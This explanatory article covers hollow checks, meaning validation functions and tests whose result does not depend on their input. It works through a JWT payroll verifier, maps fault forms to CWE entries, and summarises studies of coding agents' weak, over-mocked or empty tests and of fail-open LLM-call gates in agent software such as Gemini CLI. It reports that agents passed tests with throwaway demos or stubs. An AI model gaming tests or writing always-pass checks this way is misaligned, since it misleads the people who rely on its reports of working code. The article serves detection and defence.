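# Checks That Always Pass in AI-Generated Code and How to Detect Them

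## What it means for a check to be hollow

In software, a check is any code that decides whether to accept or refuse something. Examples include a function that validates a password, a test that a program must pass before release, a build gate that blocks faulty changes, and a statement that a machine-checked proof about a program must establish. A hollow check accepts both good and bad input because its result does not depend on the thing it should examine.

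This fault is older than AI, but it matters more now that people hand programming to coding agents, AI models that edit files and run commands in a loop until they report that a task is finished. Agents often write tests as well as code. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits (saved sets of changes) added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. Passing tests are also weaker evidence of working code than they appear to be. In the experiments of *Building to the Test* (2026), agents with access to the tests passed them with a throwaway demo and left the required library "dead or absent". *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) similarly warns researchers about dummy functions that appear to meet the acceptance criteria but do nothing real.

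### A function that verifies a login token

When a user logs in to a website, the login server often gives the browser a token, a string that the browser sends with every request so that the user doesn't have to type the password again. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) set the standard for one such format, which *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, 2020) described as widely used and deployed. A JWT contains claims, such as who the user is, when the token expires and which service it is for (its "audience"), and normally a signature over those claims.

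The login server computes the signature from the token's contents with a private key that only it holds. Anyone who has the matching public key can then test whether signature and contents belong together. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US standards institute, a signature gives assurance of two things: that the claimed signer signed the information, and that nobody modified it afterwards. If an attacker changes "clerk" to "director" in the claims, the old signature no longer fits, and the attacker cannot make a new one without the private key. (The standard also allows a message authentication code, as Jones and colleagues note. There both sides share one secret key. Nothing below turns on the difference.)

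A signature does not prove that the token is still in force, or that the login server issued it for this service and not some other one. A verifier has to look at those separately. Here is one for an imaginary payroll service, in Python:

```python
def verify_token(token, public_key, now, audience):
    claims = parse(token)
    if claims is None:
        return False      # malformed token
    if not signature_matches(token, public_key):
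        return False      # wrong signature
    if now >= claims["exp"]:
        return False      # expired token
    if claims["aud"] != audience:
        return False      # wrong audience
    return True
```

The helper `parse` returns `None` if it cannot decode the string, or if the expiry time or audience is missing. The standard makes both claims optional and lets each application decide which to require; the payroll service requires both. The helper `signature_matches` accepts only the signature algorithm the service has chosen.

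Each `return False` is a refusal site, a statement where a check rejects its input. This function has four. In other code, a refusal site may be a raised error. PyJWT's *API Reference*, the manual of a Python library for these tokens, lists separate errors for a token the library cannot decode, a mismatched signature, an expired token and a wrong audience. Under the standard, the application "MUST" reject the token if any validation step fails.

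Now the same function with its body replaced:

```python
def verify_token(token, public_key, now, audience):
    return True
```

The name, the parameters and the type of the result are as before, so no other part of the program needs to change. But a string of random letters now opens the payroll records. Suppose the project has this test:

```python
def test_valid_token():
    assert verify_token(VALID_TOKEN, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll")
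```

The `assert` line is the test oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the observed behaviour is correct. It passes when the result is true, and both versions return a true result. Coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests run, doesn't expose the hollow version either. With a valid token, the test runs six of the ten statements in the working version (everything except the refusals) and the only statement in the hollow one. Replacing the working version with the hollow one therefore raises the function's coverage from 60% to 100%.

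The example is used here because it is short and its faults are easy to see, but it does not show how AI models usually verify tokens. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) compared model-written answers with human answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The models' answers verified the signature, fixed the list of accepted algorithms and checked expiry by default, whereas the human answers frequently left out the last two. The forum accounts for some of that gap, since the human answer printed in the comparison addresses a narrower question.

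### Vacuous passes and failing open

A vacuous pass occurs when a check accepts an input without making the intended comparison. It is a single event, whereas hollowness is a property of the code. The term comes from *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026), a study of a program that verifies bundles of evidence. The gutted verifier gives a vacuous pass to both the forger and the honest payroll clerk, even though its verdict on the clerk happens to be right.

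A check fails closed if it refuses when it runs into an error or missing data, and fails open if it accepts. The honest verifier fails closed on a token without an expiry time, because `parse` returns `None` and the first refusal follows. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, defines failing open as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options. It attributes this choice to designers wanting to keep the product working and spend less on administration and support. Failing open and being hollow overlap, but they are different faults, because a check that fails open may do its job until something breaks.

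### Missing, weak and wrong checks, and stubs

Several faults other than hollow checks also let bad tokens through. The table shows the outcome for five kinds of token under five versions of the payroll service. Each bad token has exactly one defect.

| Version | Valid | Malformed | Forged | Expired | Wrong audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | accepted | refused | refused | refused | refused |
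| Weak: no signature comparison | accepted | refused | accepted | refused | refused |
| Wrong: compares issue time, not expiry | accepted | refused | refused | accepted | refused |
| Missing: service never calls the verifier | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| Hollow: `return True` | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |

A weak check examines too little. Without the signature comparison, the verifier still rejects malformed and expired tokens, but a forger can get past it by writing a token with a future expiry date. A wrong check makes a real comparison with the wrong value. The version in the table rejects a token whose issue time is in the future but accepts one that expired last year. Both kinds of check can give vacuous passes because each omits a comparison it should make. Neither is hollow as a whole, because the verdict still depends on the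 token. The label also depends on which piece of code it describes. If `signature_matches` always returned `True`, that helper would be hollow, but the verifier around it would only be weak.

A missing check and a hollow one behave identically from the outside, as the last two rows show, but they look different to someone reading the code. A reviewer who looks for places that serve payroll records without calling `verify_token` will find the missing check. With the hollow check, the call is present and its name is reassuring, so the reviewer has to read the function itself to discover that it always passes. MITRE lists "a false sense of security" among the consequences of failing open, and a hollow check has the same consequence.

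An openly marked stub is a placeholder that a developer means to fill in later. The published source of at_jet, a software library, contains one in *auth.rs*, where the comment above the authentication layer includes the words "Placeholder for authentication middleware" and a request for users to implement their own logic. A stub that returns `True` behaves exactly like a hollow check, but it is plainly labelled as unfinished. A check's name, its documentation and the code that relies on it establish what it should examine, and the label withdraws the claim that it does so. This protects users only until somebody deploys the stub without reading the comment. A stub that raises an error would be safer, because anyone who deployed it by accident would find out.

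Some code falls between a marked stub and a hollow check. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) prints a function called `confirmAuth` that SafeCoder, one of the secure-coding methods under test, produced from a deliberately adversarial prompt. The function loads whatever data it finds in a request header and returns it. According to a comment inside, it skips verifying the source. That comment hardly makes it a marked stub, because a programmer who calls `confirmAuth` sees the name and not the comment. The function raises an error when the header is absent, so its outcome is not quite constant. But it is still hollow, because its success does not depend on who sent the request, which a function of that name should establish.

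### Two borderline cases

Suppose someone wraps the signature comparison in an error handler:

```python
    try:
        if not signature_matches(token, public_key):
            return False
    except Exception:
        pass
```

The code still rejects an ordinary forged signature. But if the comparison crashes, for example because the cryptographic code cannot handle the signature's length, the handler discards the error and execution moves on to the expiry date. The signature check is hollow on that path. This matters because the sender chooses the signature's bytes and so can trigger the crash. Hill found a similar fault in his own verifier, where several comparisons caught a wrong value but were skipped when the field was deleted.

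The definition has to apply to each path through the code, because a check that works on most inputs can still contain a hollow path. How much of the check that path affects depends on other details, such as how a library reports rejections. PyJWT does so by raising errors, so a function that calls the library's `decode`, catches any error and then returns `True` discards every rejection, which makes the whole check hollow. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which AI models write programs that grade the work of agents, instructs the model never to use an error handler "to swallow a failed judgment". It also requires the grading program to tolerate malformed input without crashing. The program can meet both requirements only if the handler ends by rejecting the work.

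In the other borderline case the function is sound and its caller ignores the answer:

```python
    verify_token(token, PUBLIC_KEY, now, "payroll")
    return payroll_records(user)
```

Apache Accumulo, a database system, had a fault of this kind. Aqua Security's *CVE-2020-17533* (2020) describes versions that called the permission functions `canFlush` and `canPerformSystemActions` but in some places did not check what they returned. A logged-in user without the necessary permissions could therefore perform administrative operations such as flushing a table. The hollow check is in the operation, not in the permission function it calls, because the operation proceeds whatever the function returns. For the same reason, even thorough tests of `verify_token` would miss the fault in the payroll service. Only a test that sends a bad token to the service itself can find it.

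### Why intent is not part of the definition

Whether a check is hollow doesn't depend on why it was written. A line such as `return True` may be there because a developer forgot to remove it after debugging, because an AI model misunderstood the task, or because a model produced it just to make a test pass. A forger gets in equally easily in each case. Intent also leaves no reliable trace in the source, so a definition that required it would be impossible to apply to most code. According to MITRE's entry, most publicly reported cases of failing open resulted from implementation errors, and one of its examples is a verification step disabled by accident. Motives do matter to anyone trying to stop code generators from producing such checks.

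### Why ordinary use does not reveal the fault

A test can distinguish two versions of a function only if they give different results for the test's input. A hollow token verifier, which accepts every token, gives the same result as a working verifier for every valid token. No number of valid tokens can therefore distinguish the two, whether the tokens come from a test suite, a client demonstration or a year of staff logins.

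Real traffic contains some invalid tokens, mostly expired ones. A working verifier sends those users back to the login page, while a hollow one lets them continue. Few people report that a website has stopped asking for their password, so the fault can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. A verifier that always returns `False` gives a result that is just as independent of the token, but users would soon complain that they couldn't get in.

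Tests can also miss checks that are too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 AI-written verifiers that imposed conditions the task did not justify. For eight of them, the model's own tests had used only solutions that met the unjustified condition. More tests of that sort would not have exposed the problem, but a valid solution that the verifier rejected would have. To expose a hollow check, a test needs an invalid input that the check accepts. Four inputs would be enough for the payroll verifier, one for each refusal site, and the test with the valid token includes none of them.

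## Forms of validation code that accepts everything

A lone `return True` is only one way a token verifier can accept forged tokens. This section describes nine, most of which contain enough code to look like a working function at a glance. All nine accept the valid token in `test_valid_token`, so that test passes whichever one the payroll service uses. They differ in how hard they are to detect. A single forged token exposes four of them. Two more are exposed only by a token with one particular defect. The remaining three can go undetected even with thorough tests of `verify_token`, because the fault depends on code or settings outside it.

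### Forms that one forged token exposes

A constant result often has a working comparison in front of it:

```python
def verify_token(token, public_key, now, audience):
    if not signature_matches(token, public_key):
        log.warning("signature mismatch")
    return True
```

When a token is forged, `signature_matches` correctly returns false and the program logs a warning, but the validation function still returns `True`. Someone reading the log may notice later, but by then the forger has already seen the payroll. For a valid token, the program logs no warning and the function returns `True`, as the test expects.

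An error handler that returns success usually starts from a reasonable wish:

```python
def verify_token(token, public_key, now, audience):
    try:
        require_valid(token, public_key, now, audience)
    except Exception:
        return True       # don't lock staff out during an outage
    return True
```

Here `require_valid` makes all four comparisons and raises an error if any of them fails. It also checks a list of revoked tokens on another server, and the programmer added the handler so that a network fault there wouldn't stop everyone from working. But `except Exception` catches nearly every error in Python, including the one raised for a bad signature, so the handler accepts forged tokens too. The test uses a valid token, which raises no error, so it never reaches the handler.

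MITRE's *CWE-754*, a catalogue entry on unusual conditions that programs fail to check properly, recommends catching specific errors instead of general ones. If this handler caught only the network error, a forger could get in only during an outage. It would still fail open, however, and the entry also warns that attackers may trigger unusual conditions on purpose, which could include an outage.

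Decoding a token is easy to confuse with verifying it. An ordinary signed token encodes its claims without encrypting them, so anyone can read them without a key. A programmer who wants to know which user sent a request can therefore get the right answer, for every honest user, from this:

```python
def verify_token(token, public_key, now, audience):
    claims = parse(token)
    return claims is not None
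```

The function never uses `public_key`. A forger can write claims that name the director, encode them in the usual way and add any string as the signature. `parse` decodes the claims, and the function accepts them. The function rejects strings it cannot decode, so a test that sends random letters and expects a rejection would also pass. But acceptance proves only that the sender knows the format, so the function is hollow, like SafeCoder's `confirmAuth`, even though it rejects some input.

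A value compared with itself is harder to see, because the line that decides the matter looks like a real comparison:

```python
def signature_matches(token, public_key):
    signature = token.split(".")[2]
    expected = token.rsplit(".", 1)[1]
    return signature == expected
```

A signed token has three parts separated by dots: a header, the claims and the signature. One line takes the third part and the next takes the last part, so the function compares the signature with itself. It should have used the key to check whether the signature belongs to the header and claims. The rest of `verify_token` works, so the forger still has to write a future expiry date and the audience "payroll" into the claims, but that is easy. The test passes because the valid token's signature also equals itself.

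A subtler version reads the public key from the token's own header. The verifier does check the signature, but with a key that the sender chose. A forger can therefore generate a new key pair, sign the claims with the private key and put the public key in the header. Valid tokens still work if the login server also includes its public key. The verifier even correctly rejects a valid token in which a test has changed "clerk" to "director", because the old signature doesn't match the new claims. Only a test that signs a token with its own key pair, as the forger does, exposes the fault.

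### Forms that need one particular bad token

Programmers often guard a comparison so that it doesn't crash on missing data. In this version of the signature step, the guard removes the comparison along with the crash:

```python
    signature = token.split(".")[2]
    if signature and not signature_matches(token, public_key):
        return False      # wrong signature
```

A forger can delete the signature and leave the final dot in place. Python treats the empty string as false, so the condition is false and `signature_matches` never runs. The code then checks only the expiry date and audience, both of which the forger chose. It correctly rejects a token with a wrong signature, so a project could have passing tests for a valid token and for a wrong signature and still accept a token with no signature.

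The risk depends on who can remove the field. If the code skips the expiry comparison when `exp` is absent but checks signatures properly, an outsider cannot exploit the gap, because deleting the claim breaks the signature. The remaining danger is that the login server might mistakenly issue a token that never expires. Hill's verifier had the same structure, since it skipped comparisons when someone deleted a field from an evidence bundle. A fault in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, seems similar, judging by the title of an advisory about it. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page of a public vulnerability database, lists the June 2026 advisory, according to which OpenClaw's handlers for the chat platform Mattermost could "fall open when channel type was missing". GitHub's record of the advisory was withdrawn in August as a duplicate of another.

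An unknown value can have the same effect as an absent one. Suppose the payroll service supports two signature algorithms, RS256 and ES256, and reads the name of the algorithm from the token's header:

```python
def signature_matches(token, public_key):
    valid = True
    if algorithm(token) == "RS256":
        valid = rs256_valid(token, public_key)
    elif algorithm(token) == "ES256":
        valid = es256_valid(token, public_key)
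    return valid
```

If a forged token's header gives the algorithm as "RS257", neither branch runs and `valid` keeps its initial value of `True`. The tests still pass because they cover only the algorithms that the service supports, quite possibly with a forged token for each. Initializing `valid` to `False` would make the function fail closed.

A published token library, fast-jwt, had a related fault. A token's header can include a field called `crit`, which lists extensions the recipient must support before accepting the token. According to an April 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, fast-jwt up to version 6.1.0 accepted tokens whose `crit` field listed extensions it did not support, although the standard requires the recipient to reject them. The fault is narrower than the one in the payroll example, since the record concerns the extensions and not the signature, and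 the record rates its technical impact as "partial".

### Forms that thorough tests of the verifier can miss

Larger programs sometimes keep their checks in a list, so that different teams can add their own:

```python
CHECKS = []      # other modules add their checks at start-up

def verify_token(token, public_key, now, audience):
    return all(check(token, public_key, now, audience)
               for check in CHECKS)
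```

Python's `all` returns true unless it finds a false item, so a function that uses it to apply a list of checks, `CHECKS`, accepts any token when the list is empty. This can happen if a module called `token_checks` fills the list on import and someone deletes that import from the production start-up file. The production server then accepts every token, but the tests still pass. They import `token_checks` to test its contents, so the list is full when they send a forged token, and the function rejects it.

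With `any` instead of `all`, the function would reject every token when the list is empty, but it would also accept a token that passed only one check. A better fix is to add a line that rejects the token, or stops the program from starting, if the list is empty.

A library option can open a similar gap between the tests and production:

```python
def verify_token(token, public_key, now, audience):
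    claims = decode(token, public_key, verify=settings.VERIFY_TOKENS)
    return now < claims["exp"] and claims["aud"] == audience
```

In this imaginary library, `decode` checks the signature and raises an error if it is wrong, unless `verify` is false. Developers like this option because it lets them use made-up tokens on their own computers. With `verify` off, `decode` returns the claims in a forged token just as it returns those in a token from the login server. A test with a forged token would catch a hard-coded `verify=False`. The same test can miss the problem when `verify` comes from a setting, because the test configuration may turn verification on while the production configuration leaves it off.

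The remaining form has a perfectly sound verifier. Nobody calls it, or the caller loses its answer. Apache Accumulo's discarded permission results are one example. Python's `async` functions, which let a program do other work while it waits, make the mistake possible even for a caller that appears to test the answer:

```python
async def show_payroll(token, user):
    if not verify_token(token, PUBLIC_KEY, time.time(), "payroll"):
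        raise PermissionError
    return payroll_records(user)
```

If `verify_token` is also an `async` function, calling it without `await` doesn't run its body. The call returns an object that represents the work still to do, and Python treats that object as true. The condition `not verify_token(...)` is therefore false for every token, and `show_payroll` returns the records. Python prints a warning about the missing `await` but doesn't stop the program.

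Tests of `verify_token` itself use `await` correctly and pass, and so does a test of `show_payroll` with a valid token.

### Matching entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives each kind of mistake a number that vulnerability reports can cite. Its entries range from very general "pillars" through "classes" to more specific "bases" and "variants". *CWE-703*, Improper Check or Handling of Exceptional Conditions, is a pillar that covers many of the forms above. It is so broad that MITRE discourages assigning it to real vulnerabilities and refers people to the entries beneath it. Two of these, CWE-754 and CWE-636 (failing open), are classes that analysts may assign after careful review.

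MITRE's *CWE-390*, Detection of Error Condition Without Action, dates from 2006, long before coding agents. It is a base-level entry, the level MITRE prefers for naming root causes. One of its examples is a Java error handler that contains only the comment "do nothing, but catch so it'll compile".

| Form | Closest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Constant result after a failed comparison | CWE-390 | Good: the code finds the error and does not handle it |
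| Constant result with no comparison | CWE-393, Return of Wrong Status Code | Loose, though CWE-347 fits when the check concerns a signature |
| Error handler returns success | CWE-636 | Good; CWE-390 if the handler is empty |
| Decoding without verifying | CWE-347 | Exact |
| Value compared with itself | CWE-1025, Comparison Using Wrong Factors | Loose |
| Comparison skipped when a field is absent | CWE-636 | Fair |
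| Unknown value mapped to a harmless default | CWE-636 | Fair |
| Loop over an empty list | None; CWE-754 is the nearest | Poor |
| Library option turns verification off | CWE-347 | Exact |
| Sound check never called | CWE-347 | Good for signatures only |
| Result of a sound check dropped | CWE-252, Unchecked Return Value | Exact; CWE-253, Incorrect Check of Function Return Value, for the missing `await` |

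Three of the forms fit MITRE's CWE-347, *Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature*, because the check is supposed to verify a signature. MITRE defines this weakness as not verifying a signature, or verifying it incorrectly. The definition covers any cause, so the CWE number doesn't identify why the signature wasn't properly checked. CWE-347 wouldn't apply to the same fault in a function that validates bank account numbers.

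The two "fair" matches with CWE-636 depend on how one reads the entry. MITRE describes a fallback that follows "an error condition or failure". A missing signature or an unfamiliar algorithm is an error only if the program treats it as one, and the code in the payroll examples doesn't. In practice, analysts interpret the entry broadly; the records for both OpenClaw and fast-jwt cite it.

CWE-1025 is a poor fit for a value compared with itself. GitVerse's *mitre cwe*, a copy of the catalogue, describes a comparison "between two entities" that examines the wrong characteristics, but the faulty `signature_matches` has only one entity to compare. CWE-754 fits the empty list even less well, since it would describe the list only as an unusual condition that the program failed to check for. No entry in the table describes a check that accepts every input. A closer match could exist elsewhere in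 the catalogue, which contained 956 weaknesses when version 5.0 appeared in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

As a result, nobody can count hollow checks by looking up a single CWE entry. GCVE lists 129 vulnerabilities under CWE-636, but that entry also covers products that fall back to weak encryption, which need not involve a hollow check. The 129 also exclude hollow checks that analysts filed under CWE-347 or CWE-252.

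### When a program leaves the decision to a language model

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better view of how these forms occur in working software. It examines 40 popular open-source agents, which are programs that hand some of their decisions to a large language model (LLM). Across their combined 13.4 million lines of code, it identifies 496 places where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. The reply may determine which tool the program uses next, for instance, or whether an action is allowed. The program has to check the reply because a model can make mistakes and attackers can influence it through the text it reads.

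A missing check leaves no trace in the source, so the researchers needed a standard that did not come from the code. They used AI agents to build one:

1. One agent read each call in context and described what it had to achieve, leaving out how the code did it.
2. Another agent saw only that description and derived the constraints the call should satisfy. Across all the calls there were 2,699.
3. A separate agent saw only the code and extracted the constraints that the program actually imposed.
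4. A final agent compared the two sets and judged each expected constraint to be satisfied, partial, misplaced, missing or conflicting.

"Conflicting" means that the program permits behaviour the constraint forbids. Three of the researchers reviewed all or a sample of the agents' output and corrected it. When reviewing the expected constraints, they had no access to the code. The standard is still a reconstruction, and Weng and colleagues accept that other analysts might have drawn up slightly different constraints.

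The study does not report whether AI models or people wrote the 40 programs. Models may well have written part of the code, since some of the programs, such as Codex and Gemini CLI, are coding agents, and 30 of the 40 date from 2024 or later. Because the study does not separate that part from the rest, its figures describe popular agent software but do not show whether models produce these faults more often than people do.

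The programs did not fully satisfy 63% of the expected constraints. Most of these gaps were partial, meaning the program checked the right property for only some values or on only some paths. Conflicting verdicts were much rarer, at 130. Of these, 57 (44%) involved fail-open handling, where the program substituted a default for a bad reply or passed a failure on as a normal result. Those 57 cases make up about 2% of all expected constraints. Including milder verdicts, there were 146 fail-open gaps across 30 of the 40 systems.

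The clearest example is an optional policy gate in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. When the gate is on, a model compares a proposed tool call with a security policy and can approve the call, refuse it or refer it to the user. The gate returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty or unparseable, or if the request to the model fails. If the tool has no policy, the gate checks the call against an empty one. Five of the function's six return paths allow the call, and only a reply that parses can deny it.

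Two later guards in Gemini CLI fail closed when a checker raises an error, but the error never reaches them because the gate has already converted it into an ordinary "allow". This is the same flaw as the payroll service's over-broad error handler, except that here it also disables the working checks that follow.

Other programs in the study had different forms of the fault. STORM, a system that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it accepts the topic if the model writes a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer, much as the payroll verifier accepts "RS257". In skyvern, which operates a web browser for its user, a policy engine denied a dangerous click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the decision. JARVIS, a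 general-purpose assistant, chose a tool although its list of candidates was empty. The model had invented an identifier that happened to exist in the full catalogue, and the program did not check it against the candidates.

In these systems, 82% of the places where a program calls a model have checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% satisfy every constraint the researchers expected there. Counting checks alone would have made the systems look better validated than they are.

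Not all of these gaps are dangerous. Weng and colleagues traced each gap to see whether a bad reply could cause unauthorised actions or other harm, and judged 290 of the 1,697 technically exploitable. These included 23 of the 146 fail-open gaps, but enforcing the missing constraint would have made the attack even partly harder in only one of the 23. In the others, the harmful reply took a route that did not depend on the fail-open code. The screening also excluded gaps that can be reached only in a non-default configuration, which seems to cover Gemini CLI's gate, since users have to switch it on.

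Failures to check that a proposed action was available, as in JARVIS, were decisive far more often. Enforcing that constraint would have blocked or narrowed the attack in 23 of the 26 exploitable gaps of this kind. Across all types, the researchers triggered 38 separate faults in tests and wrote a patch for each, between 1 and 366 lines long. Every patch stopped the original attack, but some risk remained in 15 cases, often because the decision required judging meaning, which a fixed rule could not do.

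## Tests that cannot fail, and lint rules that find them

A test is hollow if it passes whether or not the program works. The payroll project's `test_valid_token` is not hollow, because it fails if `verify_token` returns `False`. But it never sends a bad token, so it cannot detect the gutted verifier (`return True`). Most of the tests below do send a bad token, which should expose the gutted verifier, but they still pass.

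### Ways to empty a test

The simplest empty test has no assertion:

```python
def test_forged_token():
    verify_token(FORGED_TOKEN, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll")
```

A test that calls the verifier and discards the result can fail only if the call raises an error. A coverage report still counts every line that the call runs. Sometimes such a test does check something useful. PyJWT's `decode` raises an error when it rejects a token, so a test that only calls it with a valid token confirms that the library accepts that token.

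Adding an assertion doesn't help if the assertion holds whatever the verifier returns. `assert result is not None` is true for both `True` and `False`. Python also has a trap of its own:

```python
    assert (result is False, "forged token accepted")
```

A programmer who writes `assert (condition, "message")` in Python wants to attach an error message, but the parentheses turn the condition and the message into a tuple, and Python treats any non-empty tuple as true. Python prints a warning about this line, but the test passes.

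An error handler can discard a failed assertion:

```python
def test_forged_token():
    try:
        assert not verify_token(FORGED_TOKEN, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll")
    except Exception:
        pass
```

In Python a failed assertion is itself an error, so the handler throws it away and the gutted verifier passes the test.

Tests that loop over a collection are harder to judge by eye:

```python
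def test_bad_tokens():
    for file in Path("bad_tokens").glob("*.jwt"):
        assert not verify_token(file.read_text(), PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll")
```

This is a good test as long as the folder contains tokens. If someone renames the folder, or runs the tests from a different directory, `glob` finds no files. The loop then runs zero times and the test passes. Another way of writing the same test hides the gap better:

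```python
    accepted = [file for file in Path("bad_tokens").glob("*.jwt")
                if verify_token(file.read_text(), PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll")]
    assert not accepted
```

Here the assertion always runs, because it is outside the loop. But if there are no files, the list of wrongly accepted tokens is empty too, and the test passes.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, found this fault in their own project, which runs AI agents and uses independent checks to decide when the agents' work is finished. They scanned 2,811 test functions and found 14 whose assertions all depended on a collection that nothing proved non-empty. Three of the 14 were security tests. One checked that no tool offered to an agent accepted a subject's identity, another that no tool took a file path, and the third that no discovery tool was "secret-shaped". All three still passed when the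 researchers disabled the code that registers tools, leaving no tools to check. A test for leaked credentials similarly passed on an empty directory.

Fourteen tests are only half a percent of the total, but the scan looked for just this one fault. Someone who spent the day fixing the same mistake elsewhere in the project had written one of the 14 earlier that day, so familiarity with the fault did not prevent it. The first version of the scanner recognised assertions inside a loop but missed the variant that builds a list of failures. The released scanner catches both, and its own tests include a deliberately empty test that it must flag.

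Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asserting that the things under examination exist before asserting anything about them. For the payroll service, an assertion could require exactly four token files, one for each refusal site. An exact count is better than requiring at least one file because it also catches the deletion of a single token.

### Mocks and copied answers

A mock can remove the code under test from the test altogether:

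```python
def test_forged_token():
    with patch("payroll.verify_token", return_value=False):
        assert not payroll.verify_token(FORGED_TOKEN, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll")
```

`patch` replaces the real function with a mock that returns `False`, so the assertion only checks that the mock returned `False`. The mistake is obvious in three lines of code but much harder to spot in a long test file, where the patch may be in a set-up function far from the assertion.

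A partial version is also easy to write, in which the test patches only the helper `signature_matches` to return `False` and then calls the real `verify_token`. This test catches the gutted verifier, which ignores the helper. But it passes when the real `signature_matches` compares the signature with itself, because the faulty helper never runs.

A mock of an external dependency can also keep a test from failing if it accepts things the real dependency would reject. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a launcher that installed a package into whichever copy of Python it found, which many operating systems don't allow. The launcher's test used a fake Python that accepted every installation, so the test passed. After they rewrote the test to check where the launcher installs packages, five of its seven cases failed against the old launcher.

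Mocks can catch bugs that an assertion on the return value misses. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, give the example of a payment function that should stop after the bank authorises a charge but calls the bank again. Its return value is correct, so an ordinary assertion passes, but an assertion that the mocked bank is called exactly twice fails because there is a third call. However, *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* found that coding agents add mocks more often than human developers do.

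To find out how good such mocks are, Ning and colleagues removed all the mocking code from 165 test suites and asked six language models and three coding agents to restore it: the mocks, their return values, and the assertions about how the program called them. Running the same model as an agent instead of on its own raised the share of Java tests that passed from 44% to between 71% and 89%. But it did not consistently improve agreement with the reference mocks or the ability to catch faults in how the program used the real component. On the assertions about calls, agents and plain models both scored about 62 out of 100 for agreement in Java, but in Python the agents averaged 45 and the models 72.

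The Python averages are not fully comparable, since the three agents shared one underlying model and the other average covers six. A mock can also be reasonable even if it differs from the reference. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a test works just because it runs.

An expected value copied from the program's own output causes a different problem. Suppose an agent runs the gutted verifier on a forged token, observes `True`, and writes this:

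```python
    assert verify_token(FORGED_TOKEN, PUBLIC_KEY, NOW, "payroll") == True
```

The test can fail, but it does so when someone fixes the verifier. A model that reads the code before writing tests risks making this mistake. According to *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), which draws on earlier experiments, incorrect code in the prompt can substantially reduce the accuracy of generated tests and their ability to find bugs.

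### Weak assertions in agents' pull requests

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, measured how strong coding agents' tests are across 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. Five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) submitted the requests to 2,807 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars each.

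For each test file in a pull request, the researchers combined the changes from all commits into one patch, producing 86,156 patches. A program then searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common test frameworks and put each patch into one of eight categories. The examples in the table apply the category definitions to the payroll verifier, where `result` is the verifier's return value.

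| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| W1, weak | No assertion | the bare call to `verify_token` |
| W2, weak | Only checks that a value exists | `assert result is not None` |
| W3, weak | Only true-or-false assertions, with no value compared | `assert not result` |
| W4, weak | Only checks that the program called a mock | `mock.assert_called_once()` |
| W5, weak | Only matches a stored snapshot of earlier output | a saved copy of the payroll page |
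| S1, strong | Compares a value | `assert result == False` |
| S2, strong | Checks an error, a type or whether something contains a value | `assert isinstance(result, bool)` |
| S3, strong | At least two distinct strong types | the S1 and S2 examples together |

The program put 80.2% of patches in the weak categories. Counting W4 and W5 as strong would have lowered this share by less than one percentage point, so almost all of the weak patches were in W1 to W3. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 384 patches by hand, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect). The program's category matched the human label in 86.7% of cases.

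A test labeled weak can still catch a fault. For a function that returns only true or false, `assert not result` checks the entire return value, so a test that supplies a forged token fails on the gutted verifier. `assert isinstance(result, bool)` counts as strong but passes for both verifiers. Banik and colleagues acknowledge that an S1 label establishes only that an equality check is present, not that it examines the right property.

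Patches also omit the rest of the file. If an agent renames a variable in a test file full of good assertions, the patch contains no assertion and is counted in W1. The figures for newly created files are more reliable because the patch is the whole file. Among those files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. This difference between agents also affects the overall figure, because Codex contributed 65% of the pull requests.

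The agents in the data were active between December 2024 and July 2025, so the study does not cover the coding agents of 2026. It also does not separate the agents' own habits from the instructions people gave them. The type of task did make some difference, with strong assertions appearing in 18.2% of patches for new features and 24.9% of patches for testing.

Maintainers merged 72.6% of the pull requests whose tests were all weak and 59.7% of those with S3 tests, but the S3 requests were much larger and came from more popular projects. After adjustment for those differences, requests with S3 tests had 1.28 times the odds of being merged.

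### Comparisons with tests written by people

The study has no human comparison group, so its 80.2% cannot show whether agents write emptier tests than people do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using 114,134 merged pull requests from January 2025 to April 2026 in 391 Java repositories. Agents took part in 18,375 of the pull requests. The researchers compared pull requests with and without agents within each repository, because projects differ in how much they use agents and how much they test.

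The agents did better on the most direct measure of an empty test, the share of new test methods with no assertion of their own. That share was 6.4% in agent-supported pull requests and 10.6% in the human group. Part of the difference may come from style, because the researchers looked only at assertions in the test method itself, and people's tests more often called helper functions, which can contain the assertions. Empty tests also clustered in a few pull requests, so the figures do not describe a typical one. Among tests of equal length that had any assertions, Milanese and colleagues found no difference in the number, at about 2.4 each.

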